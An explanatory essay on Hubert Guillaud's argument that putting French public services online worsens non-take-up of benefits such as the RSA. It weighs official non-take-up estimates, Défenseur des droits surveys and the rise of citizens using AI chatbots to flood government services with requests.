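# Hubert Guillaud on dematerialised public services and the non-take-up of rights

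## What are dematerialised services and non-take-up, and who is Hubert Guillaud?

Hubert Guillaud is a French journalist and essayist who writes about digital technology and how administrations and companies use it. He often writes about dematerialisation (*dématérialisation*), the replacement of paper forms, counters and face-to-face contact with online procedures. He argues that it shuts out the people who depend most on public services, and that many of them therefore never receive benefits they are legally entitled to, a situation known as non-take-up (*non-recours*).

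Guillaud was editor-in-chief of InternetActu, an online magazine about digital technology, for years. He still held the post when Berthier (2021) interviewed him in *Une politique numérique de gauche est-elle possible ?* about whether the left could have a digital policy of its own. Souveraine Tech's interview *Tous les rouages du numérique, du sol au plafond* (2022) also introduces him as an expert at the Fing, a French think tank on the internet. He now writes Dans les algorithmes, a site of editorials and book reviews. In September, Guillaud (2026) reviewed an essay by Irénée Régnauld on the politics of French tech in *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*. Two months later, in *L'IA pour faire des économies dans le secteur public ?*, Guillaud (2026) doubted that artificial intelligence would save governments as much as they hope, since citizens use the same tools to send them more requests.

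His book *Les algorithmes contre la société* (La Fabrique, Paris, 2025) argues that the calculations administrations and companies now use to sort people for benefits, university places or jobs are political choices presented as technical ones. Guillaud holds that these calculations mostly serve to save money and to control people, and that those with the least bear most of the harm. He also attacks the scoring of benefit recipients for risk of error or fraud, which is a separate controversy from the one about access.

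### An RSA claim, on paper and online

The RSA (*revenu de solidarité active*) is France's means-tested minimum income. Most recipients get it from the CAF (*caisses d'allocations familiales*), the local funds that also pay family benefits and housing aid. *Non-recours au RSA* (2026), a study by DREES, the statistics department of the French social ministries, gives the main rules. A claimant must normally be at least 25, live in France and not be a student, and must first have claimed everything else she is entitled to. The fund adds up her household's income over the previous three months and tops it up to a floor that depends on her family and housing. In May 2026 a single person with no income could get up to 652 euros a month. The amount is fixed for three months, then recalculated.

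Under the paper system, the claimant filled in a form about her household, her housing and those three months of income, attached copies of her documents, and posted everything or handed it in at a counter (*guichet*). The person at the counter could notice a missing page or ask whether she had thought of housing aid. Every quarter she declared her income again on another form.

The questions are much the same online, but she first needs a device and an internet connection. She also has to open an account with an email address and a password, prove who she is, find the right page and upload her documents. Requests for missing documents arrive electronically, so she has to keep checking for them. The quarterly declaration has also moved into the account. It now takes less effort, because since April 2025 the administration has used monthly data on wages and benefits to fill in the income figures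 in advance. The pre-filling applies to the declarations, though, and DREES still classes the RSA as a benefit that people must ask for.

In *Vers l’État plateforme*, a 2019 essay on the administration's move online, Mazet points out that the change affects conversations with the administration as well as forms. These conversations have moved to email, text messages and chat. Users increasingly had to book appointments at a CAF or a prefecture online, and often could not make first contact or register in person.

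This complicates the distinction between optional and online-only services, which much of the later argument depends on. Someone who cannot use an optional online service can still go to the counter, but an online-only service has no other route. Mazet's examples of online-only services were student grants, applications for social housing, registration as a job-seeker and the prime d'activité, an income supplement for low-paid workers. The RSA was not on his list, and its claimants have kept a paper form, but the form is less useful to someone who needs help filling it in and can only book an appointment online. A service can therefore be close to online-only in practice even when the rules allow other routes. Mazet found that nobody had drawn up a full list even of the procedures that were formally online-only.

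### Action Publique 2022

Administrations had been putting procedures online for years before the state set a target for all of them. In October 2017 the government launched Action Publique 2022, a programme for reforming the administration. One of its six principles gave priority to digital transformation, with the aim of having every public service online by 2022. More than 20 million tax households already declared their income online in 2017.

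Those figures come from the Défenseur des droits' *Dématérialisation et inégalités d'accès aux services publics* (2019), which also gives a fair summary of the official case. The Défenseur des droits is France's independent rights ombudsman, established under article 71-1 of the Constitution and an organic law of 29 March 2011. The name refers to both the institution and its head. The institution takes complaints against public services free of charge and can demand documents, mediate, make recommendations and submit observations to a court, but it cannot overturn an administration's decision.

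The government wanted better service for users and more trust between them and the administration. It expected online procedures to make information and documents easier for most people to obtain, and to save the administration money. Users would also avoid the trip and the queue, which at some counters was long and led only to an appointment. In some cases, the government expected non-take-up to fall, because a procedure can be simplified and partly automated when it moves online. The Défenseur des droits accepted this last point in principle and cited the RSA and the prime d'activité as good examples, but recommended a law to prevent any procedure from being available only online.

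So the state expected dematerialisation to reduce non-take-up, but Guillaud says it makes the problem worse. It can do both, for different people. A worker who would never have queued for a form may fill it in on a laptop in ten minutes, while a man who has no laptop and used to ask at the counter may no longer apply.

### Non-take-up and its rate

Non-take-up is the situation of people who are entitled to a benefit or right and do not receive it, most often because they have not claimed it. The rate is a simple fraction:

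non-take-up rate = entitled people who do not receive the benefit ÷ all entitled people

Suppose 200 households in a town are entitled to the RSA and 130 receive it. The non-take-up rate is the share of entitled households that do not receive it, which is 70 ÷ 200, or 35%. Dividing by the 130 recipients instead would give 54%, the number of households missing out relative to the number receiving the benefit. Both kinds of percentage are in use. For the RSA, DREES estimates that about 630 million euros goes unpaid each quarter. That is 29 to 32% of what the benefit would cost if every entitled household received it, and 41 to 46% of what it actually costs.

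French researchers usually sort non-take-up into four types, following the political scientist Philippe Warin and Odenore, a research observatory in Grenoble:

- **Not knowing.** A man turns 25, has no income and lives with his parents. He has never heard that he can now claim the RSA in his own name.
- **Not claiming.** A self-employed woman knows about the RSA. She expects her earnings to recover, or does not want to be on benefits, and leaves it.
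- **Claiming without receiving.** A claimant sends in the form, misses a request for one more document, and the file goes no further.
- **Not being offered.** A caseworker sees someone who qualifies and does not bring the benefit up.

These types can overlap. A person who gives up halfway through an online claim has arguably both claimed and not claimed. Mazet also stresses frictional non-take-up, which is related to the third type and was given that name by Wim Van Oorschot and Antoine Math in 1996. It occurs when a person already in the system goes without some or all of a payment for a time, although other entitlements are open, as when someone's RSA stops for two months over an unread email.

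### Why the rate is hard to measure

A benefit fund has records of the people it pays but no file on someone who never applied, so it cannot simply count everyone it should be paying. Statisticians have to find these people in other data, apply the benefit rules to them, and check whether they received anything.

Early estimates of RSA non-take-up came from surveys. Allegre, in *France's RSA income support*, questioned the much-quoted rate of about 35%, partly because the national family benefits fund had taken it from a survey, and respondents misremember or misreport what they earn. Hannafi, Le Gall and colleagues (2022), in *Mesurer régulièrement le non-recours au RSA et à la prime d'activité*, used administrative records instead and estimated 34% for 2018. However, their income data were annual, while the RSA depends on income in three particular months, so they had to reconstruct monthly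 incomes.

The 2026 estimates come from Cécile Gayet at DREES, who could observe monthly income directly. She matched a large official survey of household incomes with the monthly records of wages and benefits, which left her with 35,215 households. For each household, she reproduced the funds' calculation as closely as the data allowed and compared the result with what it had received. DREES's *Non-recours à la prime d'activité* (2026) applies the same method to the income supplement. Until then, poor monthly data had kept anyone from studying who was missing out on the supplement.

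| Last quarter of 2021 | RSA | Prime d'activité |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled households | 1.5 to 1.7 million | 6.6 to 7.1 million |
| Entitled households receiving nothing | 560,000 | 3.4 million |
| Non-take-up rate | 33 to 37% | 48 to 52% |
| Share of the money due that goes unpaid | 29 to 32% | 43 to 46% |

These are the latest official rates, for the end of 2021. They are ranges because the simulation and the payment records do not match for some households. About 180,000 households received the RSA although they were ineligible by Gayet's calculation. If the calculation is wrong about them, they count as entitled, and the rate is 561,000 ÷ 1,683,000, or 33%. If the calculation is right and the fund paid them in error, they are excluded from the denominator, and the rate is 561,000 ÷ 1,505,000, or 37%.

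The range covers only part of the possible error. Both ends assume that the model never makes the opposite mistake of declaring a household entitled when it is not. If such a household rightly received nothing, it would count as non-take-up, and the payment records would not reveal the error. Other assumptions also affect the estimate. For the prime d'activité, Gayet treated every young worker as a separate household. DREES reports that the rate would have been 44 to 48% if she had left them all in their parents' households.

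The estimates cover only people in ordinary housing in metropolitan France. They leave out the overseas departments and anyone living in a hostel or on the street, though these groups matter to an argument about exclusion. The estimates also miss most frictional non-take-up, because a household that receives any amount in the quarter counts as having taken up the benefit, even if the fund owed it twice as much.

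However, the headline figure overstates lasting non-take-up, because it includes households that may simply not have got round to claiming. Of the households missing out on the RSA at the end of 2021, 26% had become entitled only that quarter, and 36% would no longer be entitled in the next. DREES found that 22 to 25% of households entitled for two or three quarters running went without the benefit throughout, which is a better guide to lasting non-take-up.

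The amounts lost, adjusted for household size, also differ between the two benefits. About a third of the households missing out on the prime d'activité were losing less than 50 euros a month, while 41% of those missing out on the RSA were losing 400 euros or more.

DREES's *Le non-recours aux prestations sociales en France et en Europe* (2022) reports older estimates for other benefits. Half of the single people entitled to the minimum old-age pension did not receive it in 2016, and the non-take-up rate for unemployment insurance was 30% in 2018–2019. When Guillaud spoke to Berthier in 2021, he cited an overall average of 30% from the charity Secours catholique. That is on the low side compared with the official figures for individual benefits. All of these rates, including his, combine the four types of non-take-up, so they count people who have never heard of the RSA together with people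 who gave up on the website.

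## What does Guillaud argue about putting public services online?

Guillaud was linking algorithms to austerity by February 2018, when InternetActu published his *L'austérité est un algorithme* ("Austerity is an algorithm"), which ANAS, the French association of social workers, later cited. Renaissance Numérique's *Digitalization of administrative processes and inequalities, with Clara Deville* (2024) records that he was also a partner in a public discussion of the sociologist Clara Deville's book on people applying for social rights. His argument is easiest to follow in the 2021 interview with Berthier, four years before *Les algorithmes contre la société*, though its steps are scattered through a broad attack on digital technology that also covers video surveillance, school records and supermarket tills.

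### From cheaper procedures to missing claimants

Guillaud told Berthier that the dematerialised version of a service always wins when judged on cost alone. An online yoga class needs no room and can take more people, a banking app costs less than thousands of advisers in branches, and an electronic travel card costs less than hundreds of ticket counters. His point was that anyone who wants to keep a counter needs a criterion other than cost, not that the dematerialised service is always better.

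Guillaud's examples include only the provider's costs. When a CAF closes a counter, it saves salaries and rent, but the claimant may spend an afternoon scanning payslips at a library, or a social worker may do it for her. The CAF's accounts don't include the time either of them spends. The official aims went beyond cutting costs, so Guillaud is describing how he thinks administrations decide in practice, and he does not document any particular closure as evidence.

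Guillaud also argues that people without internet access, who were once shut out only of the digital world, now lose access to physical services too. He called digital technology a toll for entering the city. His main example was the health pass, which people had to show at cinemas and restaurants during the pandemic, and he expected the same QR codes to spread to transport and other services. The pass was a temporary measure, so it is a weak basis for a prediction. The CAF appointments that people can only book online are a better example.

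He also thinks that turning an information sheet into a database changes its nature as well as its medium. A paper RSA file is used only when someone opens it, but once the same details are in a database, the fund can sort them with millions of others, match them against other bodies' records and recalculate the payment whenever a figure changes. Guillaud fears that administrators then forget the people behind the files and manage poverty cheaply instead of trying to end it.

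As a result, claimants' payments change more often. Guillaud gives the example of housing aid, which is recalculated every three months. He says people who need 150 or 200 euros a month towards the rent mostly need to know what they will have in the long term. Mistakes also spread further when services act on one another's data. In 2022 he complained to Souveraine Tech about fully digital administrations that automatically cut off someone's rights over an overpayment of a few euros. He cited a report by the association Changer de Cap, which found that a change in income of 50 or 100 euros could trigger an automatic check. In three quarters of the cases it observed, all of the person's benefits stopped, including those that nobody was checking. The association may well have seen the worst cases, so the proportion is weak evidence about recipients in general, but the losses in these cases still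 count as frictional non-take-up.

Guillaud proposes judging a welfare service by its generosity and by how many people it reaches, rather than by its cost or the overpayments it recovers. A fund that gets back every overpaid euro but fails to reach many of the people entitled to the RSA is doing badly by that test. However, the number of recipients also rises when more people become poor, so the take-up rate would be a better measure.

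He asks why the state builds tools to catch people who receive too much, such as the CAF's risk scoring, but none to help people claim what they are owed. He puts benefit fraud at 1 to 10 billion euros and tax fraud at 100 billion or more, yet says that French courts have convicted more people of benefit fraud than of tax fraud since 2016. He uses Secours catholique's 30% estimate to argue that the state is looking for the wrong errors. He describes non-take-up as growing but gives no earlier figure for comparison, and he does not say how much of it online procedures cause. He does not cite the Défenseur des droits in the interview.

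So the link between websites and unclaimed benefits is the part of Guillaud's argument that he supports least, though it is what most readers would take from it. The charity has since made the link more directly in its magazine *Résolutions*, where Leclerc-Laurent (2024) wrote that dematerialisation had produced unequal access to rights and left out the most precarious people.

Guillaud also makes the stronger claim that administrations automate above all to reduce the number of recipients, but he offers little evidence for this motive. The pre-filled RSA declaration fits the claim badly because it makes staying on the benefit easier, although it may also reduce overpayments. His argument about access doesn't depend on this claim, since a fund that only wants to save on salaries can still lose claimants by accident.

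### Why a non-digital alternative is not enough for him

Berthier asked whether people should fight to keep a human alternative in services of general interest. Guillaud thought this was too little to ask for. He said that if campaigners ask only for an alternative to survive, it will be left with very little. He pointed to how few motorway tolls still have someone in the booth.

For example, suppose a benefit office has four counter staff and half its visitors move online. Management cuts two posts, so the queue stays the same length. More people give up on it, and the next year management uses the lower attendance to justify another cut. In 2019 the Défenseur des droits recommended a law against online-only procedures, but a counter open two mornings a week would still satisfy such a law.

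Guillaud therefore suggested, tentatively, that the state could define how many counter staff the population needs, as it does with doctors, though he gave no ratio. The comparison is not wholly encouraging, since France planned its number of medical students for decades and many areas are still short of doctors. But if staffing were judged by need rather than attendance, a counter that few people use now could still be understaffed.

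He also wants the state to pay aid automatically. Nobody would have to claim, so this would help both people who have never heard of the RSA and those who gave up on the website. But to pay someone who has not claimed, a fund has to know their income, household and housing, mostly from other bodies' files. This is hard to reconcile with Guillaud's position in the same interview, where he attacks the cross-matching of databases and calls for less data and fewer calculations. The law could let funds use the data to pay people and forbid them to use it for checks, but he has little faith in legal limits of that kind. He notes that French police may use facial recognition only in cases of "absolute necessity", yet they use it more than a thousand times a day.

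Guillaud also proposes calculating entitlements once a year. A cleaner who gets 180 euros a month in housing aid and works extra hours for one quarter would then keep the 180 euros until the end of the year. But someone who loses her job in March cannot wait until January for a new calculation, so Guillaud would base it on whichever period favours the recipient. That protects her, but the state would also go on paying people whose incomes have recovered. He would presumably accept this, given how he wants to judge the service.

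Guillaud is vaguest about "de-digitising" (*dénumériser*). He wants society to decide which areas should be kept free of computers, and considers prohibition the one response governments have barely tried. But his clearest example is keeping police, prefectures and social services out of children's school files, which is not a procedure for claiming benefits, and he admits that it is hard to know what to de-digitise and how.

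Guillaud accepts some digital tools, and he told Berthier that we should also imagine digital technology that helps people. The American data scientist Ben Green gives a good example in a book that Guillaud reviews in *Pour un réalisme algorithmique* (2026). Green was working with Boston's emergency services on faster response times. The data showed that most call-outs were for people who needed social services more than urgent medical care. Green stopped looking for a better way to distribute ambulances and proposed a dedicated community team, which gave those people better care and freed the ambulances. The data analysis led to more staff where people needed them, which is close to what Guillaud wants for counters.

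### Claimants and administrations that both use AI

By 2026 many claimants could get help with their claims from AI chatbots, which the state had not built for them. Guillaud's November editorial is about the consequences for the administration. He takes most of his examples, and the phrase "arms race", from an August article in *The Economist* about Britain. The Department for Work and Pensions uses AI to process claims and detect fraud, while claimants use chatbots to write their claims and improve their chances. A platform called Objector AI charges about 50 euros to go through planning documents and draft an objection to a building project. Guillaud compares this to recruitment, where applicants' AI systems already write to employers' AI systems. He wonders what will happen when the CAF's AI agent runs out of tokens, the units of text that AI companies use to set their charges.

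*The Economist* estimates that British people could recover some 20 billion pounds of aid that they are entitled to but do not claim. This is better read as an upper limit than a forecast, since many people will still not claim, even with a chatbot's help. The magazine treats the money as a cost to the state, but paying it would be a success by the test that Guillaud proposed in 2021.

He relies on *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), which defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service that AI agents, including ordinary chatbots, cause and that substantially strains the service. The study covered 12 countries, including France, and 13 areas of government. A language model with web search first named 2,288 services where flooding might be happening. Further model calls researched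 and criticised the cases, and a human reviewer made the final decision on each. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and a public statement from officials or a reputable source attributing the change to AI; 84 cases qualified.

Officials pointed to AI in 58 of the cases. Nineteen cases came from justice and legal services, and nine from benefits and social protection. In 87% of cases, a chatbot cheaply produced legally sophisticated text and the user generally did the rest by hand. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that these claimants were more likely to win.

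The method cannot show how common flooding is or how much of any surge AI caused. Only 25 cases have figures for volume over time, and in some of those the increase began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Guillaud overstates the results when he writes that flooding is greatest in justice, regulatory complaints and benefits. Those areas supplied the most cases, but that may be because officials notice a 4,000-page letter sooner than a few thousand extra forms.

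In the heading of the editorial's last part, Guillaud asks about the risk of "un État automatisé sans recours", an automated state without appeal (*recours* is also the second half of *non-recours*). His earlier interviews suggest why this would worry him. An administration that receives too many machine-written letters has a reason to answer them by machine, and someone whose benefits stop over a few euros would then have nobody to explain it to. Governments have moved somewhat in this direction, introducing AI tools in response to the flooding in 21 of the 84 cases, but the great majority of these tools handle a single step, such as spotting fake medical certificates in Brazil. Laws in many countries also restrict fully automated decisions.

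French evidence on savings is mixed. IGF, IGAS, IGA (2026), the state inspectorates for finance, social affairs and administration, report that feedback from users of AI in public bodies already confirms gains in time, quality and working conditions, as well as fewer errors. None of these gains necessarily reduces a budget, however. An official report on the economy ministry, *L’intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques* (2024), found real savings that were smaller than first estimated, with a target of 61 million euros a year for five AI systems. It also warned that AI could increase the workload of the departments using it. Guillaud expects roughly the same, although he attributes the extra work to citizens' use of AI.

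### Does AI help for claimants weaken his argument?

Chatbots weaken part of Guillaud's argument, because they can reduce many of the obstacles to claiming online. According to Schmitz and colleagues, agents can put rules into plain language, check a person's details against the conditions for a benefit, fill in forms, find documents and keep track of deadlines. A claimant who has a phone but cannot follow administrative French may now get further alone than she would have in 2021. An agent that checks for new entitlements could also reach people who do not know that a benefit exists, if someone has set it up for them.

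The cases collected so far mostly show people using AI to write text, and Schmitz and colleagues saw no sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own. Help with writing is more useful for a letter of appeal than for an RSA claim, where people often struggle with the account, the identity check or the upload. Agents that use websites may already be more common than the cases suggest, since a form filled in by an agent looks the same as any other. But the most capable agents cost money, and none of them helps someone who has no device.

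Guillaud has his own reason to doubt that the help will reach the right people. In *IA : un conflit de classe* (October 2026), he argued that attitudes to AI follow class lines, with enthusiasm at the top and hostility at the bottom. He bases this on what he has seen in his own circles, and concedes that his worldview can be "a bit binary". If use follows attitudes, the people who gain most from AI will be those who already manage well online. There is some evidence against that prediction. Schmitz and colleagues describe people in South Korea with less legal knowledge using AI to bring civil claims, and they cite research that found a dramatic increase in people representing themselves in US federal courts. People can dislike AI and still use it when they cannot afford a lawyer.

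A more serious problem is that governments may respond to a surge in requests by making applications harder again, which is the quickest way to stop it. They can charge fees, check identities, limit the number of requests or require appointments. Governments had already taken such measures in 14 of the 84 cases. Many countries forbid fees for welfare applications, but governments there can still use the other measures, which deter poor people and those with weak digital skills the most. As a result, requests made with chatbots could lead to a harder procedure for claimants who have never used one.

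Schmitz and colleagues also complicate Guillaud's defence of the counter, because they classify in-person appointments and the closing of online channels as ways of suppressing demand. A counter lets someone without a laptop apply, but a compulsory visit may end the claim of a carer who cannot leave the house. Guillaud's proposal to staff counters according to need works only if people can also apply online.

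Like Schmitz and colleagues, Guillaud sees a case for paying people without waiting for them to apply. This would make the flood of applications unnecessary, but the payments would still have to be funded. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so a large rise in claims would exceed them, whatever the cause. Schmitz and colleagues think governments unable to raise a budget to meet full take-up are likely to cut the benefit. Guillaud's remedies depend on a state that is willing to pay, and he told Berthier that only a left-wing programme could produce one.

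### The case for a public AI assistant

In *La France a besoin d’une révolution bureaucratique. L’IA pourrait la rendre possible*, published in the online review *Le Grand Continent*, Alexandre Pointier (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the failings of French bureaucracy. He proposes a public AI assistant that would accompany each citizen through life events, and argues that AI gives the state possibilities that earlier digital technology did not. According to the article's tagline, too much fear of Orwellian surveillance leads us to resign ourselves to a Kafkaesque bureaucracy.

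Pointier shares some of Guillaud's suspicions. He opens with America.gov, a portal that Donald Trump launched on 29 September 2026, which answers questions asked in everyday language by drawing on 29,000 federal sites. It runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. The man who led its design had previously digitised the retirement of federal employees while the administration was pushing them out. Pointier wants an assistant under public control, with guarantees built into the architecture of the system. He rejects both Chinese-style surveillance and this kind of state, which subcontracts public access to its services to American technology companies.

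In 2021 Guillaud asked why the state did not build systems to help people claim benefits. Pointier's assistant could be such a system. If it started from an event such as a birth or a lost job, it could tell people about benefits they had never heard of, which an online form cannot do. People would also avoid the commission that private claims companies take. The assistant would be less helpful to people who have no device or do not trust the state with a record of their lives. Because it costs less per conversation than a member of staff, it would also give administrations another reason to close counters, unless something like Guillaud's staffing rule prevented them.

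Guillaud and Pointier disagree most sharply about safeguards. An assistant that follows someone through births, jobs and illnesses needs the connected files that Guillaud objects to. Pointier relies on the system's design to prevent their misuse, but in 2021 Guillaud judged technical limits on access too easy to get around.

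## What has the Défenseur des droits found about online public services?

Guillaud explains how online procedures might shut people out, but he documents few cases. The Défenseur des droits has handled thousands and has also surveyed the general population. Complaints can show how someone lost access to a service, but they come only from people who decided to contact the institution, and the Défenseur des droits' *Relations des usagères et usagers avec les services publics* (2017) acknowledged that complaints give only a glimpse of what happens. A random survey can estimate how common a difficulty is, but it gives much less detail about what went wrong.

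In 2023 the Défenseur des droits received 138,000 complaints, of which more than 92,000 concerned public services. In June 2026 Claire Hédon, then the Défenseur des droits, told journalists that complaints had grown by more than 70% in her six years in office and could reach nearly 200,000 by the end of the year. She said part of the increase came from the institution being better known, so the trend doesn't measure how much services have worsened. François-Noël Buffet, a former minister, has been Défenseur des droits since 23 July 2026.

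### Car registrations and residence permits

The 2019 report was partly a response to several thousand complaints about driving licences and vehicle registration. The state had moved both procedures online as part of a reorganisation of its local offices, the prefectures, and they quickly became one of the main reasons people contacted the Défenseur des droits.

The Défenseur des droits made recommendations for several points at which an online application can fail. Suppose a man buys a used car and applies online for the registration certificate, but a technical fault stops him from finishing and the administration treats the failure as his fault. The institution asked for a clause protecting users in that position. It also asked for a guaranteed period for corrections, because users may have no way to change a wrong entry, and for an alternative payment method for people without a bank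 account. Some users paid private companies to handle procedures that the administration offers without a service charge, and the institution asked public services to stop sending people to those companies.

This man may own a good laptop and use it every day. He is excluded because the service is badly designed and nobody is there to correct the mistake. Training courses and cheaper internet access would not fix that.

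The consequences are more serious for foreign nationals, who apply for many residence permits through a platform called ANEF (*Administration numérique pour les étrangers en France*). *Relations des usagers avec les services publics* (2025) mainly presents the survey, but it also summarises what the Défenseur des droits has learned from complaints about the platform. ANEF's many technical faults, together with the difficulty of getting an appointment at a prefecture, have prevented people living legally in France from renewing their permits.

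A woman with a job and two children could start renewing her residence permit in time, be blocked by the online platform, and find no appointment at the prefecture. Once her permit expired, she could no longer prove to her employer that she may work, or to the CAF that she meets the residence condition for her benefits. She would lose money because an online procedure failed. A strict calculation of non-take-up would still leave her out, since on paper someone without a valid permit is no longer entitled to the benefits.

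### What had changed by 2022

The 2019 report made 35 recommendations. The institution reviewed progress on them in a follow-up, available in English as the Defender of Rights' *Dematerialisation of public services* (2022), and found some improvements. Smartphone ownership had reached 84%, and 85% of homes had an internet connection. The state was paying for digital advisers and opening local help centres. Its agreements with the family benefit funds and the employment service now included the aim of offering contact through several channels.

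Yet researchers estimated that some 13 million people had difficulty with digital technology, the same number as in 2019. That figure covers difficulty of any kind, so it isn't a count of people who go without their benefits. INSEE, the national statistics institute, counts only people who can't use digital devices because they don't know how, and put them at 15.4% of the population in 2021.

The Défenseur des droits attributed the lack of progress partly to a shift of work from the administration to users. Users now have to buy the equipment, find the right information, understand the administration's vocabulary and complete the form without an error that could lose them the benefit. Staff used to do some of this at the counter. The institution described the user as a co-producer of the service against their will, and wrote that users do more "so that the administration can do less". Relatives,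 charities and social workers take on much of the rest, at a cost that nobody has assessed. This supports Guillaud's objection to judging services on cost alone.

The transfer also harms people who do get their benefits. A retired man who always filled in his own forms may now have to give his daughter his password. He still receives his pension supplement, so non-take-up figures don't include him, but he has lost some independence. The Défenseur des droits described this as a risk of "digital dependency" among older people.

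Other groups face obstacles that no amount of help from relatives would remove:

- **Disabled people.** In 2019 only 5% of public websites were accessible to them. A blind claimant can have a computer, a fast connection and excellent skills and still be stopped by a picture puzzle meant to keep out robots.
- **Prisoners.** They have to deal with the administration like everyone else, but prisons don't give them effective access to its websites. The institution had asked for that access in 2019 and found in 2022 that prisoners were still being refused it.
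- **Foreign nationals.** Before ANEF, many already struggled with online booking systems that had no free appointments.

People in poverty often face cost and isolation together. In the 2016 survey, 20% of people who had money problems and nobody to help them had no internet access, against 8% of people without money problems. Age matters even more. INSEE found that in 2024, 38.8% of people aged 75 or over had used an online public service in the previous year, compared with 94.9% of those aged 30 to 44. Some of the older people may have had nothing to apply for, or had someone else apply for them.

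Despite these findings, the Défenseur des droits does not oppose online services. In 2019 it called the move online fundamentally positive for the quality of public services, citing a survey in which 90% of people who had contacted the tax authority were satisfied with how easy it was to declare and pay online. In 2022 Hédon wrote of "undeniable benefits", particularly for users who are comfortable with digital technology and whose situation is simple.

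A salaried employee with one employer has a simple tax return, while an RSA claimant may have had three short contracts, a move and a separation in the same year. High satisfaction with online tax returns is therefore weak evidence of how well online RSA claims work for the people who need them.

In 2019 the Défenseur des droits wrote that depriving even one person of their rights through dematerialisation would be a failure for democracy. By that standard, one well-documented complaint is enough to show a failure. But a government deciding how many counters to reopen needs to know how many people are affected.

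### How common are difficulties with procedures?

The Défenseur des droits first carried out its *Accès aux droits* ("Access to rights") survey in 2016. For the second wave, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 5,030 people by telephone between October 2024 and January 2025. It drew landline and mobile numbers at random, picked one person at random in each household, and called up to 20 times if nobody answered. The Défenseur des droits weighted the answers to match the census. This sample is much better than a web panel for studying digital exclusion, but it leaves out the overseas departments, people without a telephone and everyone over 79.

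The institution's headline result is that 61% of respondents have difficulty with administrative procedures, compared with 39% in 2016. However, the list of possible answers changed between the two waves, both for this question and for one about difficulty resolving a problem with a public service in the previous five years.

| Answer | Procedures, 2016 | Procedures, 2024 | Problems, 2016 | Problems, 2024 |
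|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 39% | 46% | 58% |
| Rarely | 18% | not offered | 20% | not offered |
| Sometimes | 15% | 45% | 22% | 35% |
| Often | 6% | 16% | 9% | 7% |
| Very often | not offered | not offered | 3% | not offered |

The 39% for 2016 includes the 18% who answered "rarely". The institution originally reported 21% for that survey because it counted those people as having no difficulty. Comparing 21% with 61% would wrongly suggest that difficulties had almost tripled.

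The comparison of 39% with 61% is more reliable. The 2024 survey did not offer "rarely" as an answer, so people with very occasional trouble had to choose "never" or "sometimes". Those who chose "never" would have lowered the 2024 figure. The missing answer is therefore unlikely to have caused the rise, and may have hidden part of it. The share answering "often", which was an option both times, also rose from 6% to 16%.

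The fall in problems from 54% to 42% is weaker evidence, because the missing answer could itself have lowered the figure. If 12 of the 20 percentage points for "rarely" moved to "never", that would account for the whole fall. Frequent problems probably did become less common, since the combined share for "often" and "very often" fell from 12% to 7%.

The Défenseur des droits suggests that dematerialisation may explain both trends, by making procedures harder for some people and problems quicker to settle for those who are at ease online. This is a plausible hypothesis, but the survey cannot test it because the 2016 questionnaire did not ask people whether they could complete procedures online. In 2024, 49% managed online procedures alone, 36% needed occasional help, 8% could not manage alone and 7% avoided them by choice. Among people who often had difficulty with procedures in general, only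 28% managed alone online. The online format may not be the only cause, since someone who finds administrative French hard to follow would also struggle with a paper form.

The rise was also largest in groups where Guillaud's argument would not lead us to expect it, and many people who used to cope now have some trouble. The share of people having difficulties rose from 31% to 57% among managers and intermediate professions, and from 41% to 62% among manual and clerical workers. Among people aged 55 to 79, it rose from 30% to 59%, almost as high as among the young.

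Repeated trouble is even more common among the poor. The Défenseur des droits' *Accès aux droits et discriminations* (2026), published in July as the last volume of the survey, compares people at risk of poverty and insecurity with everyone else. According to *Un rapport documente "le cumul de discriminations" chez les plus précaires* (2026), an article in ASH, a magazine for social workers, a quarter of those at risk often have difficulty with procedures, against 15% of the rest of the population. Among people receiving benefits, 30% of those at risk had had a payment reduced or suspended, compared with 21% of other recipients. Some of these decisions will have been correct, because insecure work makes incomes go up and down. Even so, a family whose housing aid stops is much worse off than a manager who loses an afternoon to a faulty website.

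Among people who had had a problem with a public service, 72% found it difficult to contact someone, nearly twice the share in 2016. Among those whose problem was with a CAF, the share was 82%.

The Défenseur des droits concludes that direct contact works best, and its figures support this for visits. Of the people who went in person, 72% had their problem resolved, compared with 67% of those who telephoned and 56% of those who wrote a letter. But 66% of those who used email or the internet also did, about the same as for callers. The press kit issued with the survey includes the other three figures but omits this one. People also tried more than two channels on average, so it is hard to say which one solved the problem.

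### Who gives up on a right?

The survey comes closest to non-take-up when it asks whether people have, in the past five years, given up on a procedure to obtain a right they could claim, such as a benefit or the recognition of a status. In all, 23% said yes. They could give several reasons:

| Reason for giving up | Share of those who gave up |
|---|---|
| Procedure too complex | 70% |
| Lack of time | 34% |
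| No reply from the administration | 24% |
| Too long a wait for an appointment | 23% |
| Online only, and no computer or internet | 7% |
| Fear of the administration's reaction | 7% |

Seven per cent of 23% is about 1.6% of the adults surveyed, so few people gave up simply because they could not get online. That figure is a minimum for the effect of dematerialisation, because people who found a website confusing may have cited complexity instead, and closing a counter can lengthen the wait for an appointment. But websites do not account for all of the 70%, since the rules for the RSA are complicated on paper too.

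People who have difficulty with procedures are about twice as likely to have given up on a right (28%) as those who never do (14%). Past treatment is more strongly linked to giving up. Half of those who said a public service had discriminated against them had given up on a right, compared with 20% of everyone else. Of the people who had chased up a problem without success, 48% had done so.

The Défenseur des droits also used the answers to sort respondents into four groups. The group it calls "empêchés" ("prevented") makes up 7% of the population. None of its members can complete an online procedure alone, 62% left school without the baccalauréat and 67% have no job. Yet only 25% had given up on a right, about the same as the 24 to 26% in the two large middle groups, who have only occasional difficulty. Among users with no difficulty, the figure was 13%. The prevented group may persist because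 they depend on the money, and 91% of them have someone close who can help. Of those who gave up, 31% said it was because the procedure was online, a reason given by none of the users without difficulty.

The 23% is a share of all adults, not of those entitled to a particular benefit, so it is not a non-take-up rate. Respondents also judge their own entitlement, and some will be wrong. Someone who is entitled to the RSA but has never heard of it answers no, while someone who gave up in 2021 and successfully claimed in 2022 answers yes. The survey therefore cannot be used to check the official rates, and neither can the complaints.

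### Can users choose how to deal with the administration?

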